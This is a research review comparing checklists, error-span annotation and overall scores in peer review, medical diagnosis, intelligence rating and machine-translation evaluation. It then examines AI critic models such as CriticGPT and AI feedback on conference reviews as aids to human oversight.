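In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo and colleagues randomly varied whether a Spanish medical journal suggested a checklist to a paper's reviewers and whether it added a statistician as a reviewer. Assessors scored 115 papers before and after review without knowing which kind of review each had received. Suggesting a checklist raised scores by 0.9 points more than ordinary review did, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding a statistician raised them by 5.5 points.

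The team's next trial, published in 2011, gave some papers an extra review by a methods specialist who worked through the relevant checklist. Those papers improved by about 0.25 points more than the others on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant when the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the checklist, because the other papers did not get an extra specialist review.

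*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* (Speich and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger trials involving seven journals. Some reviewers received an email asking them to check ten important items that authors often leave out. Published reports of clinical trials covered 69% of the items when reviewers were sent the email, compared with 67% under normal practice. Published plans of future trials covered about 46% in both groups.

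These trials measured the final papers, so they don't show exactly what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer may have spotted a gap that the author never filled, or ignored the email. This hardly matters to an editor, because sending a list did not produce noticeably better papers. But the result is weaker evidence about what happens when reviewers have to answer every question. The statistician's much larger effect suggests that reviewers lacked knowledge more than reminders, as did some of the developers who missed the MD5 flaw.

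### Doctors making a diagnosis

Diagnosis is closer to an accept-or-reject decision, because a case usually has a correct answer. Medical checklists mostly either give general advice, such as to consider what else the illness could be, or list specific possibilities or signs to check.

Staal and colleagues (2022) combined experiments on checklists and similar reasoning aids, and found that they improved diagnostic accuracy by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This effect is small, but it could be worthwhile for an aid that takes almost no effort to use. An experiment by Sibbald and colleagues (2013) suggests that such aids may help by prompting people to check the evidence again. Trainee doctors diagnosed a heart condition on a simulator, then reviewed their answer with a checklist. The checklist helped those who could re-examine the simulator, but not those who had to rely on memory.

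Kämmer and colleagues tested a list of specific diagnoses in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021). Ninety medical students worked through six simulated cases. Some only gave a diagnosis, some also wrote down the alternatives they considered, and some did both with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. In half of the cases with a list, the researchers deliberately left out the correct diagnosis.

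Students without a list were right 49% of the time, while those with a list that included the correct diagnosis were right 75% of the time, one of the largest gains from any checklist in this research. Including the answer among 17 options is a much stronger hint than asking whether the student has considered alternatives. It also requires someone to know the plausible answers beforehand, which is often possible for a patient with chest pain but much less likely for a new kind of software or an original argument.

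### Scoring intelligence reports

The IC Rating Scale is based on the standards in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. Assessors rate how well a report describes its sources, explains its uncertainty, considers alternatives, argues logically and so on, mostly on a scale from poor to excellent. Before asking whether such scores are accurate, we need to know whether different assessors give the same report similar scores.

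In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 experienced essay markers score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters first spent two hours practising and agreeing on how to interpret the criteria. Even so, the reliability of a single rater's scores was only 0.37, which means that roughly 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from differences between raters and from random error.

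Averaging scores greatly improved reliability, to 0.61 with three raters and 0.90 with all 15. Removing one criterion, on the use of charts and other visual material, raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. So an unclear criterion can make a rubric worse, even if it measures something desirable.

Two earlier experiments in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tested whether practice helps. In the first, 41 postgraduate students studied the rubric and then scored 27 reports. In the second, 36 others also spent 45 minutes agreeing on a score for a sample report.

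| Measure, with equal weights | Without practice | With practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of the average of three raters | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 0.29 | 0.61 |

The practice session probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The second experiment used only 13 reports, and the 95% interval for reliability ran from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen the reports that raters disagreed about most in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement would have been due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without any practice. Reliability also depended on how the ratings were combined. A more complicated system, which required minimum levels on particular criteria, had a reliability of about zero before practice and 0.49 after it.

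The correlation with experts is evidence that the rubric measures part of what they regard as good reasoning. It doesn't show that the rubric measures accuracy, because the experts, members of the SWARM team who knew the problems well, were also rating the reasoning. One ICD 203 criterion is "makes accurate judgments", but raters in these experiments scored it by whether the report's judgment was unclear, conditional or unconditional, so a wrong judgment could earn full marks if it was clear and unconditional.

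Some raters noticed this kind of problem and told Marcoci and colleagues that the rubric rewarded "box-ticking". A report could gain marks for separating evidence from assumptions under neat headings, even if it separated them badly. A report that explained a probability incorrectly could score lower than one that didn't try to explain it. Tim van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, also questions how efficient the scale is and how it treats expertise.

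Supporters make a more limited claim. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) describes the standards as necessary but insufficient for good analysis, and says they raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". It reports that even many critics consider the standards an improvement on what came before. The claim is plausible, because requiring every report to describe its sources should catch the worst cases. Testing it would require comparing how often poorly and highly rated reports turned out to be right.

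### Does a checklist hide what it leaves out?

One rater in the ICD 203 study complained that a report had scored very highly without answering the question. Critics of checklists worry about this kind of failure, because people who concentrate on the listed faults may overlook others they would have noticed in free-form review.

Radiology provides the most striking evidence for the worry that reviewers told to look for one thing will miss others. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan also showed a breast tumour 9 centimetres across, and 66% failed to report it. When 30 other radiologists looked for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The researchers didn't randomly assign radiologists to the two searches, but differences between the groups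 are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Evidence from code review is more reassuring. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers could see an existing comment about one type of bug. They didn't overlook other types, though the researchers had expected them to. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes another experiment, in which some reviewers read the automated tests before the main code. They found more bugs in the tests than the other reviewers did, and the same share of bugs in the main code. But Spadini and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also found that these reviewers reported fewer problems that would make the main code hard to maintain.

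Braz and colleagues removed every known problem from the code except the two security flaws, so their experiment couldn't show whether telling developers to think about security made them worse at finding ordinary bugs. A better test would plant some faults that the checklist covers and some that it doesn't, and count how many of each the reviewers find.

Kämmer and colleagues gave students lists of possible diagnoses, some of which left out the correct one. Students were right 75% of the time when the list included the correct diagnosis, 43% when it didn't, and 49% with no list. The difference between 43% and 49% was not significant, so incomplete lists may do less harm than these figures suggest, or none. If we take the figures at face value, lists improve accuracy overall when they include the correct diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases, because 0.19 × 75% + 0.81 × 43% is roughly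 49%.

That is an easy target for common illnesses, which suggests that a broad list is usually worth the risk. The radiologists, by contrast, had only one thing to find. Reviewers can reduce the danger by reading the work before they open the checklist, although none of these experiments tested that order. The danger is greater when authors know what is on the list. A programmer who has seen the checklist will fix the listed faults before submitting the code, so the remaining faults are more likely to be unlisted.

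## Does marking errors in the text give better ratings than one overall score?

Reviewers who write span-level comments mark the faulty words. Unlike reviewers with a checklist, they decide for themselves what to look for. Researchers have compared these comments with overall scores most directly in machine translation. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest in which people rate thousands of translations, and its organisers have changed the rating format several times.

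### Three ways to score one sentence

In direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and gives it one score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks each error and labels its type and severity, and a formula turns the labels into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks each error as minor or major, without naming its type, and then chooses an overall score from 0 to 100.

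The German sentence "Die Tabletten dürfen nicht mit Milch eingenommen werden, weil sie sonst schlechter wirken" means that patients must not take the tablets with milk, because they would work less well. A system might translate it as "The tablets need not be taken with milk, because otherwise they work less good." The overall scores in the table are invented, but the MQM penalties come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

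| Format | What the rater records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct assessment | One score | 70 out of 100 |
| MQM | "need not": major mistranslation (5 points); "less good": minor grammar error (1 point) | 6 penalty points, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst |
| ESA | "need not": major; "less good": minor; then one score | 40 out of 100 |

A rater using direct assessment might give 70 because nearly every word is right, or 20 because the sentence turns a warning into a matter of choice. Someone who sees only the number can't tell which error the rater noticed. In ESA, the rater first marks "need not" as a major error and can still see the mark when choosing a score, which is meant to make the score more careful.

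Raters using MQM don't choose the total score, but the formula that sets it can be crude. Six slightly awkward phrases would also get a 6-point penalty, although most patients would much rather have those than a reversed warning. Freitag and colleagues gave major errors a weight of 5 because that best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They didn't test whether readers find a major error five times as harmful as a minor one.

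### Better raters or a better format?

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 contest, including several by humans. The resulting rankings were very different from the contest's. For Chinese to English, the contest's raters had scored only one human translation and ranked it last out of nine, while under MQM the two human translations took the top two places.

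Marking errors may not explain this result, because the raters changed as well as the format. Many of the contest's raters were crowd workers, and for Chinese to English they compared each translation with a human one instead of with the original. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals give each passage a single score from 0 to 6, which helps separate the effect of the raters from that of the format. Ten sets of translations make 45 pairs, and the published rankings show how many pairs each group put in the same order as MQM.

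| Languages | Crowd workers, one score | Professionals, one score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 41 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Chinese to English | 27 of 45 | 44 of 45, with the other pair tied |

Guessing would match about half of the pairs, so the crowd workers did little better than chance on Chinese to English. Professionals using the same simple scale reproduced nearly all of the MQM ranking. Most of the improvement in the rankings therefore seems to have come from using professional raters. A complete test would also have had crowd workers use MQM, to see whether marking errors helps people with less expertise.

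The format may matter more for individual passages. The professionals' single scores for these had a correlation of only about 0.5 with their colleagues' MQM scores on Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of scores agree about which item is better. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four. This doesn't show which format was right when they disagreed, and two groups of professionals would have disagreed somewhat even with the same format.

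Freitag and colleagues concluded that single scores from professionals seem good enough for a contest, but that developers need MQM to compare systems of similar quality. They point out that MQM showed larger gaps between some systems. But the two scales have different ranges, so a larger gap in points doesn't by itself mean that MQM separates systems more reliably. Agreement between raters is better evidence. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it was 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English when raters used MQM, significantly higher than when they used single-score formats.

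### Marking errors and then giving a score

MQM is expensive because raters need training in its error types. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested whether ESA could give similar results more cheaply. They used 13 sets of English-to-German translations from the 2023 contest, one of them by humans. Experienced MQM raters scored the translations with MQM, while bilingual speakers and translators scored them with ESA. The contest's own high-quality MQM ratings served as the ground truth for ranking the systems.

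The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words. Raters saw both versions, so the researchers could check whether the raters noticed the errors.

| Measure | ESA | MQM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical time per passage | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Pairs of systems ranked as in the contest's MQM ratings | 74 of 78 | 74 of 78 |
| Correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
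| Correlation with the same raters' scores two months later | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The same, using Kendall's tau | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Damaged version got a worse score | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 76% |

ESA was about 30% faster than MQM and ranked the systems equally well. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA rating cost about a third as much. This is a strong practical reason to use ESA when the goal is to find the best system.

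The agreement figures are less convincing. The two groups of MQM raters used different software and saw the translations in a different order, and one group marked more than six times as many errors per passage as the other. Comparing the two groups was bound to make MQM look bad. Raters' agreement with their own earlier scores is a fairer test, but on that test ESA did better than MQM on one measure and worse on the other.

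The planted errors are useful because they don't depend on opinions about what counts as an error. MQM raters were more likely to mark them, while ESA raters were more likely to give the damaged version a worse score. An ESA rater can notice a problem and lower the score without marking anything. But some raters who missed the damage would have scored that version lower by chance, so the 86% figure overstates how many noticed it.

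Kocmi and colleagues also found that direct assessment ranked the systems less accurately than ESA, but they took the direct assessment scores from the original contest instead of collecting new ones. The raters may therefore have differed in skill or care. To learn whether marking errors first improves the final score, researchers would need to randomly assign similar raters to score with or without marking errors.

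Using MQM as the ground truth also penalises formats that catch problems MQM raters routinely miss. If MQM raters tend to overlook a dull style, for example, a format that leads people to notice it will look less accurate. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of ground truth favoured their own MQM raters over ESA. The same caution applies to the results of Freitag and colleagues, who called their MQM ratings a "platinum standard" and judged the other formats against them.

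### How much depends on the rater

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, give an example of how differently people can use the same format. They collected new ESA ratings for eight sets of English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest, using native Russian speakers with verified advanced English.

These raters typically spent about two and a half minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the contest, and marked an average of 3.34 errors instead of 0.65. Their overall scores separated the eight sets of translations into six statistically distinct groups, while the contest's scores for the same passages produced two. The new raters' instructions included extra examples of errors, but the format was otherwise almost the same.

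Another group of 13 professional linguists spent over six minutes per passage and marked 4.66 errors in each on average. They used a new format with ten main error types, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Their results can't show how much the format helped, because they were also better qualified and took longer. But the separate scores suggested that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still writing less naturally, a difference that one overall score would hide.

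More marks don't always mean better ratings, since a fussy rater can mark harmless choices as errors. But the ESA raters in Kocmi and colleagues' experiment seem mostly to have missed errors rather than invented them. The contest's thorough MQM raters had also marked 93% of the errors that the ESA raters found, while the ESA raters found only 29% of the errors that the MQM raters marked. An organisation that switches to marking errors but still allows half a minute per paragraph may benefit little.

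### Comparing several translations at once

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional raters used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated in the 2025 contest, and MQM for those two. For 2026, WMT planned contrastive evaluation based on ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting data include 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. Each mark has a severity but no error type, so the organisers have largely given up MQM's more detailed diagnosis.

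*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations one, two, three or four at a time. With three on the screen, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, because raters didn't have to keep rereading the original. The average disagreement between two raters fell from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale.

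Showing translations side by side is clearly faster and seems to make scores more consistent. There is only weak evidence that it helps raters find errors, though one reason for using it is that an error in one translation may help them notice errors in another. Raters marked fewer errors per passage when they saw three translations (1.5) than when they saw one (1.9). A translation tended to score about half a point lower when a better one was on the screen, which is too little to matter much for rankings.

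A separate, smaller test changed only the instructions and the scale, adding a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores meant. Raters took 11% longer, but they marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, and their average disagreement fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Explaining what the scores mean may be one of the easiest ways to improve any rating form, although this evidence comes from only four sets of translations.

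### Starting from somebody else's marks

Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, so an AI system could search first and let people correct its marks. But raters may anchor on those marks, accepting wrong ones or no longer looking for errors in unmarked text.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters ESA forms in which GPT-4 had already marked errors. Raters could edit these marks before choosing the overall score themselves. The time per passage, which determines the cost, fell only from 58 seconds to 52. The time per marked error fell much more, from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because the final forms contained over three times as many marks.

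Raters kept many of GPT-4's error marks. When GPT-4 had marked exactly one error, they left the passage unedited 62% of the time and removed the mark 28% of the time. They ended with an average of 1.63 marked errors per passage, close to GPT-4's 1.51 and far above the 0.45 that people marked without help. These figures don't show whether the AI found real errors that people had missed or people were reluctant to delete its mistakes.

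Planted errors provide a better test. The researchers damaged some translations and made sure the AI had not marked the damaged words. Assisted raters still marked these words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted raters, so the existing marks didn't stop them from searching for more errors. But assisted raters gave the damaged version a worse score only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted raters. Perhaps the other marks had already lowered the scores of both versions, leaving a smaller gap between them.

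Zouhar and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was low, partly because raters made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. This rules out raters becoming steadily lazier, but they could have relied on the AI too much from the start. Agreement between raters' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Some of this may be real improvement, but raters who see the same marks before scoring will tend to agree even when the marks are wrong.

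Bias in the AI can also pass into the ratings. GPT-4's marks and the assisted raters' scores both ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using marks from two different models.

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators revised existing error marks made by themselves, a colleague or an AI system, without knowing which. The table gives results for Chinese to English, then English to German.

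| Who made the first marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New marks per 100 existing marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same rater | 81%, 83% | 8%, 6% | 11%, 10% | 30, 41 |
| Another rater | 62%, 67% | 13%, 12% | 25%, 21% | 59, 55 |
| AI system | 48%, 48% | 23%, 28% | 29%, 25% | 174, 202 |

Even people who rechecked their own work added at least 30 marks for every 100 they had already made. A second look therefore seems to help mainly because people find errors that were missed the first time. It also made independent groups of raters agree more about which translations were better. The groups had not seen each other's marks, so the shared starting point that complicates Zouhar and colleagues' results can't explain this increase.

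To test for anchoring, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document in each language pair. Each false mark showed a major error in words that three earlier raters had all left unmarked. On average, raters left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. Individual raters varied widely. In English to German, the median rater kept 13.5% and one rater kept 78.8%. An organisation could plant a few false marks in ordinary work to identify raters who accept nearly everything.

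Starting from AI marks saved these professionals only 12% of their time in one language pair and 2% in the other. They still had to read everything, and in their first ratings they had found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. Thorough raters may therefore save little time with AI marks but still produce better ratings. In almost every comparison, the AI marks brought raters closer to the revised human ratings, which Riley and colleagues used as their best estimate of the truth.

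### Faults that have no passage to mark

Suppose the translation of the sentence about tablets stopped after "milk". It would leave out the reason for the warning, but raters would have no wrong words to highlight. ESA therefore includes a "missing" tag that raters can mark. The tag records that something is absent, but not what the translator left out or where it belonged.

Reports and arguments have the same problem on a larger scale. A report might describe five drug trials accurately but leave out seven others that found no benefit. A reviewer who checks the text phrase by phrase may mark nothing, since every sentence and citation could be correct. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know that the other trials exist, or at least ask how the author chose these five.

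Counting marks can also misrepresent how serious the errors are. One mistake can require several marks, as when choosing the wrong German verb also makes its auxiliary verb wrong. Penalties also grow with length. If a paragraph contained the tablet sentence twice, its MQM penalty would rise from 6 to 12, although the translation would be no worse. In an essay, by contrast, a single mark on a false premise may have little effect on the rating even if the whole conclusion depends on that premise.

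An overall score can take such faults into account. When Kocmi and colleagues applied the MQM formula to the ESA raters' marks, the resulting scores ranked systems less accurately than the same raters' overall scores. They also agreed less with expert ratings of individual passages, with a tau of 0.170 compared with 0.227 for the overall scores in one group, and 0.236 compared with 0.250 in the other. The marks seem to contain only part of what these raters knew about a translation's quality, which is a good reason to ask for both marks and an overall score.

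### Training AI systems on marked errors

Marks could be especially useful for training because they show which sentences contain errors. If a long answer gets only an overall score, such as 4 out of 10, the training process has no information about which sentence lowered it.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested error marking in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. People marked factual errors and irrelevant or incoherent passages in answers to questions, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model, which scores answers during training, for each kind of fault. The model for missing information scored the whole answer, since there was no passage to mark. A system trained with these reward models made fewer errors than one trained on people's preferences between whole answers.

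The comparison changed both where the feedback applied and how many kinds of fault it distinguished, so either change could have helped. A second experiment tested only the first change. The researchers used the same automatic toxicity detector to score a text either after every sentence or only at the end, and scoring after every sentence worked better. This suggests that accurate feedback on each part helps a system learn, but it doesn't show that people's marks are accurate enough.

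Ramos and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage in translation. They trained models by using an automatic error detector to reward or penalise individual words. The resulting translations did better on both automatic measures and human ratings than those from models trained with one score per sentence.

Human marks have been less useful for training a system to detect errors. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports that training on human labels alone was only slightly better than the baseline in preliminary experiments. The developers suspect that raters were inconsistent, so they trained on marks from a strong AI judge instead. Their explanation is plausible, since *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between two rounds of human marks was at most 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical marks.

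Marking errors with AI is also becoming much cheaper than having people do it equally well. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a system that detects errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost. But researchers judge such systems by comparing their marks with experts' marks, so a system could score well while missing the same errors the experts miss. Planting errors in the text would help with this too, because researchers would know where those errors are.

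### Highlighting doubtful passages for readers

Even people who read an AI system's answer without rating it need to notice mistakes. Developers can highlight passages that are likely to be wrong. A highlight doesn't give a reason, unlike the comments that OpenAI's CriticGPT writes about code, and it doesn't supply evidence that would settle whether the passage is wrong.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had participants use an AI search tool to choose between cars. Participants tended to rely on the tool's answers even when they were wrong. Colour-coded highlights showing the system's confidence substantially increased how often people spotted incorrect information, and improved their decisions. This is good evidence that highlighting can help with simple facts that people can check.

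*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlights on AI code suggestions with 30 programmers. The programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked code that a separate model predicted programmers would edit. Marking the code to which the generating model had given the lowest probability did not help. A model can give a low probability to a harmless variable name, for instance, because many other names would have worked equally well.

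Even accurate highlights can make people miss more errors if they stop reading the rest of the text. Suppose readers normally find 50% of errors, and a tool highlights 40% of them. If readers recognise 90% of the highlighted errors, they find 36% of all errors. They must then find about 23% of the unhighlighted errors to do as well as they did without the tool. If the tool highlights 70% of errors, readers will do better with it even if they ignore everything else.

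## When an AI writes the critique, does its form matter?

A critic model is an AI system that writes critiques of another system's output. Because it explains what is wrong, it can do more of a reviewer's work than a highlighting tool can, but it can also do more damage by raising a plausible objection to something correct.

A critique's content is the faults it identifies, the truth of its claims about them, and any fix it suggests. Its layout is how it presents that content, such as in notes on quoted lines, a paragraph, or labelled fields that software can read. Layout can change content, since a critic that has to quote a line for every note may leave out faults that don't belong to any line. Researchers therefore have to keep the content the same to test whether layout itself matters.

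### Training a critic on planted bugs

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques for human evaluators. OpenAI developed the idea further with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

CriticGPT quoted pieces of the code and wrote a comment under each quotation. In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's address started with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT quoted the check and warned that an attacker could get around it with a similarly named folder.

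The training had five steps:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it during a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. They compared several critiques of the altered code and rated how thorough and helpful each was, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.
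4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting bugs in code makes critiques easier to rate. A contractor rating a critique of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or whether the critique has missed something serious. With a planted bug, the contractor knows at least one bug the critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

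### Missed bugs and invented bugs

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. OpenAI used a search procedure to control this trade-off. The software began a quotation, which forced the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. It generated four versions, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and began another quotation in each. After four rounds it had 28 critiques, and it chose the one with the highest value of:

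reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the software picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. As in the checklist example at the start, the best setting depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

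### Humans, critics and teams

In the experiment, CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the humans' more than 80% of the time.

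CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs, which may differ from the mistakes that AI systems make on their own. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors still preferred its critiques over human-written ones 63% of the time. That test may have favoured the human critics, because it included only bugs that a person had already caught.

Some contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. These teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The teams included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though people working alone included the fewest. For a given number of false complaints, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT at any setting, which is good evidence that people were filtering its comments usefully.

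None of this directly measured whether people gave more accurate verdicts. All the code in the main tests had a known bug, so the tests couldn't measure how often a critique would lead someone to reject correct code. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs would produce better training data and a better model.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" reports an experiment that came closer to measuring people's verdicts. It used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with one of these answers, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers the first had called flawless. But the 24% covers only answers that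 CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference doesn't show how much reading a critique helps with a given answer. Some readers may also have accepted mistaken objections.

Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so the comparison with human reviewers is now mostly of historical interest. We also can't tell from the study whether the quoted layout helped, because OpenAI didn't test the same criticisms as ordinary paragraphs. Quoting would probably help least with complex bugs, which McAleese and colleagues note can involve many lines and be hard to pin to one place.

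### Damaging good critiques

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a critique useful by making critiques of video descriptions worse in one respect and observing the effect. In their system, a model describes a video, a trained person writes a critique, and the model uses the critique to revise its description. The person then edits the critique until the revised description is right.

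The researchers had another model damage these critiques in three ways. If the original critique says that a man is wearing black, not white, an inaccurate version says he is wearing blue, not white. An incomplete version leaves out the correction. An unconstructive version says only that he isn't wearing white. The researchers then trained models on each set of critiques.

| Critiques used in training | Picked the better description | Similarity of new descriptions to the reference |
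| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, checked by a second person | 89.8% | 18.2 |
| Original, before the second check | 73.1% | 14.8 |
| Unconstructive | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| Incomplete | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| Inaccurate | 47.1% | 12.1 |

The first column of results is easier to interpret, because guessing would score 50%. The similarity score measures shared sequences of words, so a good description that uses different wording can score lower.

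All three kinds of damage to the critiques made the trained models much worse, and inaccuracy was the most harmful. A model trained on inaccurate critiques couldn't tell the better description from the worse one. This doesn't prove that accuracy always matters more than completeness, because the alterations may not have been equally severe. The scores also measure models trained on many critiques, so they don't show how much one bad critique would harm one revised description.

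The experiment is still strong evidence that content matters, because it changed what the critiques said and left their layout much the same. The low score for unconstructive critiques also suggests an improvement to review forms. Many have space only for what is wrong, and adding a box for what would be right could make the answers more valuable for training. The second check also had a large benefit, nearly 17 percentage points, and didn't require a new form.

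### Better answers and better verdicts

A critique can improve an answer even if the critic can't tell whether the answer was right. Suppose a critic writes "check the units" under every physics answer. Some wrong answers will improve when the original model checks its units. But the critiques won't help someone decide which answers to accept, because they are all the same.

This distinction matters for *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a strong model answered a question, a smaller, weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. With one attempt per question, accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions out of 198. On 60 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two problems. The gain was much larger on a test of following explicit instructions, where accuracy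 rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

The weak model's advice may not fully explain the impressive instruction-following result. Jin and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the strong model reread and revised its answer without a critique. Rereading alone could be enough for the model to follow an instruction it had missed.

They also report larger gains when the models had up to 16 attempts and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On the science questions, this score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. But these questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A critique that only made the model change its answer more often could therefore raise the score. The gain would be useful in practice only if someone could recognise which attempt was right.

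Jin and colleagues also compared good critiques, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, with bad critiques, which had done the reverse. They reused both kinds on other attempts at the same question. The table shows results for the science questions with four attempts.

| Critique | At least one of four answers right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74.8% |
| Best | 80.3% |
| Random | 72.2% |
| Worst | 68.2% |

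Bad critiques were worse than none, which fits the results for damaged critiques in the video study. However, the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the best critiques, and some of those critiques may have helped by suggesting the right option.

Their training method also depends on an answer key, because they trained the strong model only on critiques that had led to a correct revision and passed a check for relevance. The model's average accuracy on 121 other science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, but finished at 39.3%. The method may be useful when answers are available for training, but these results don't yet show that a weak critic can supervise a stronger model when nobody knows the answers.

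### AI comments on human reviews

Critic models can also comment on the work of human reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, tested this in a randomised trial for its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which quoted comments from a review and suggested improvements. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

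The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers then updated 26.6% of those reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted about 18% of the system's suggestions. The feedback led some reviewers to revise their reviews, but most made no substantive changes.

It is less clear that the changes made reviews more accurate. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with the originals, AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, and reviewers who revised their reviews typically made them longer. The paper cites research showing that a review's length strongly influences how people rate it.

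One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question was more specific and didn't ask for results the paper already had. We can't tell from this change whether the reviewer's opinion of the paper became more accurate.

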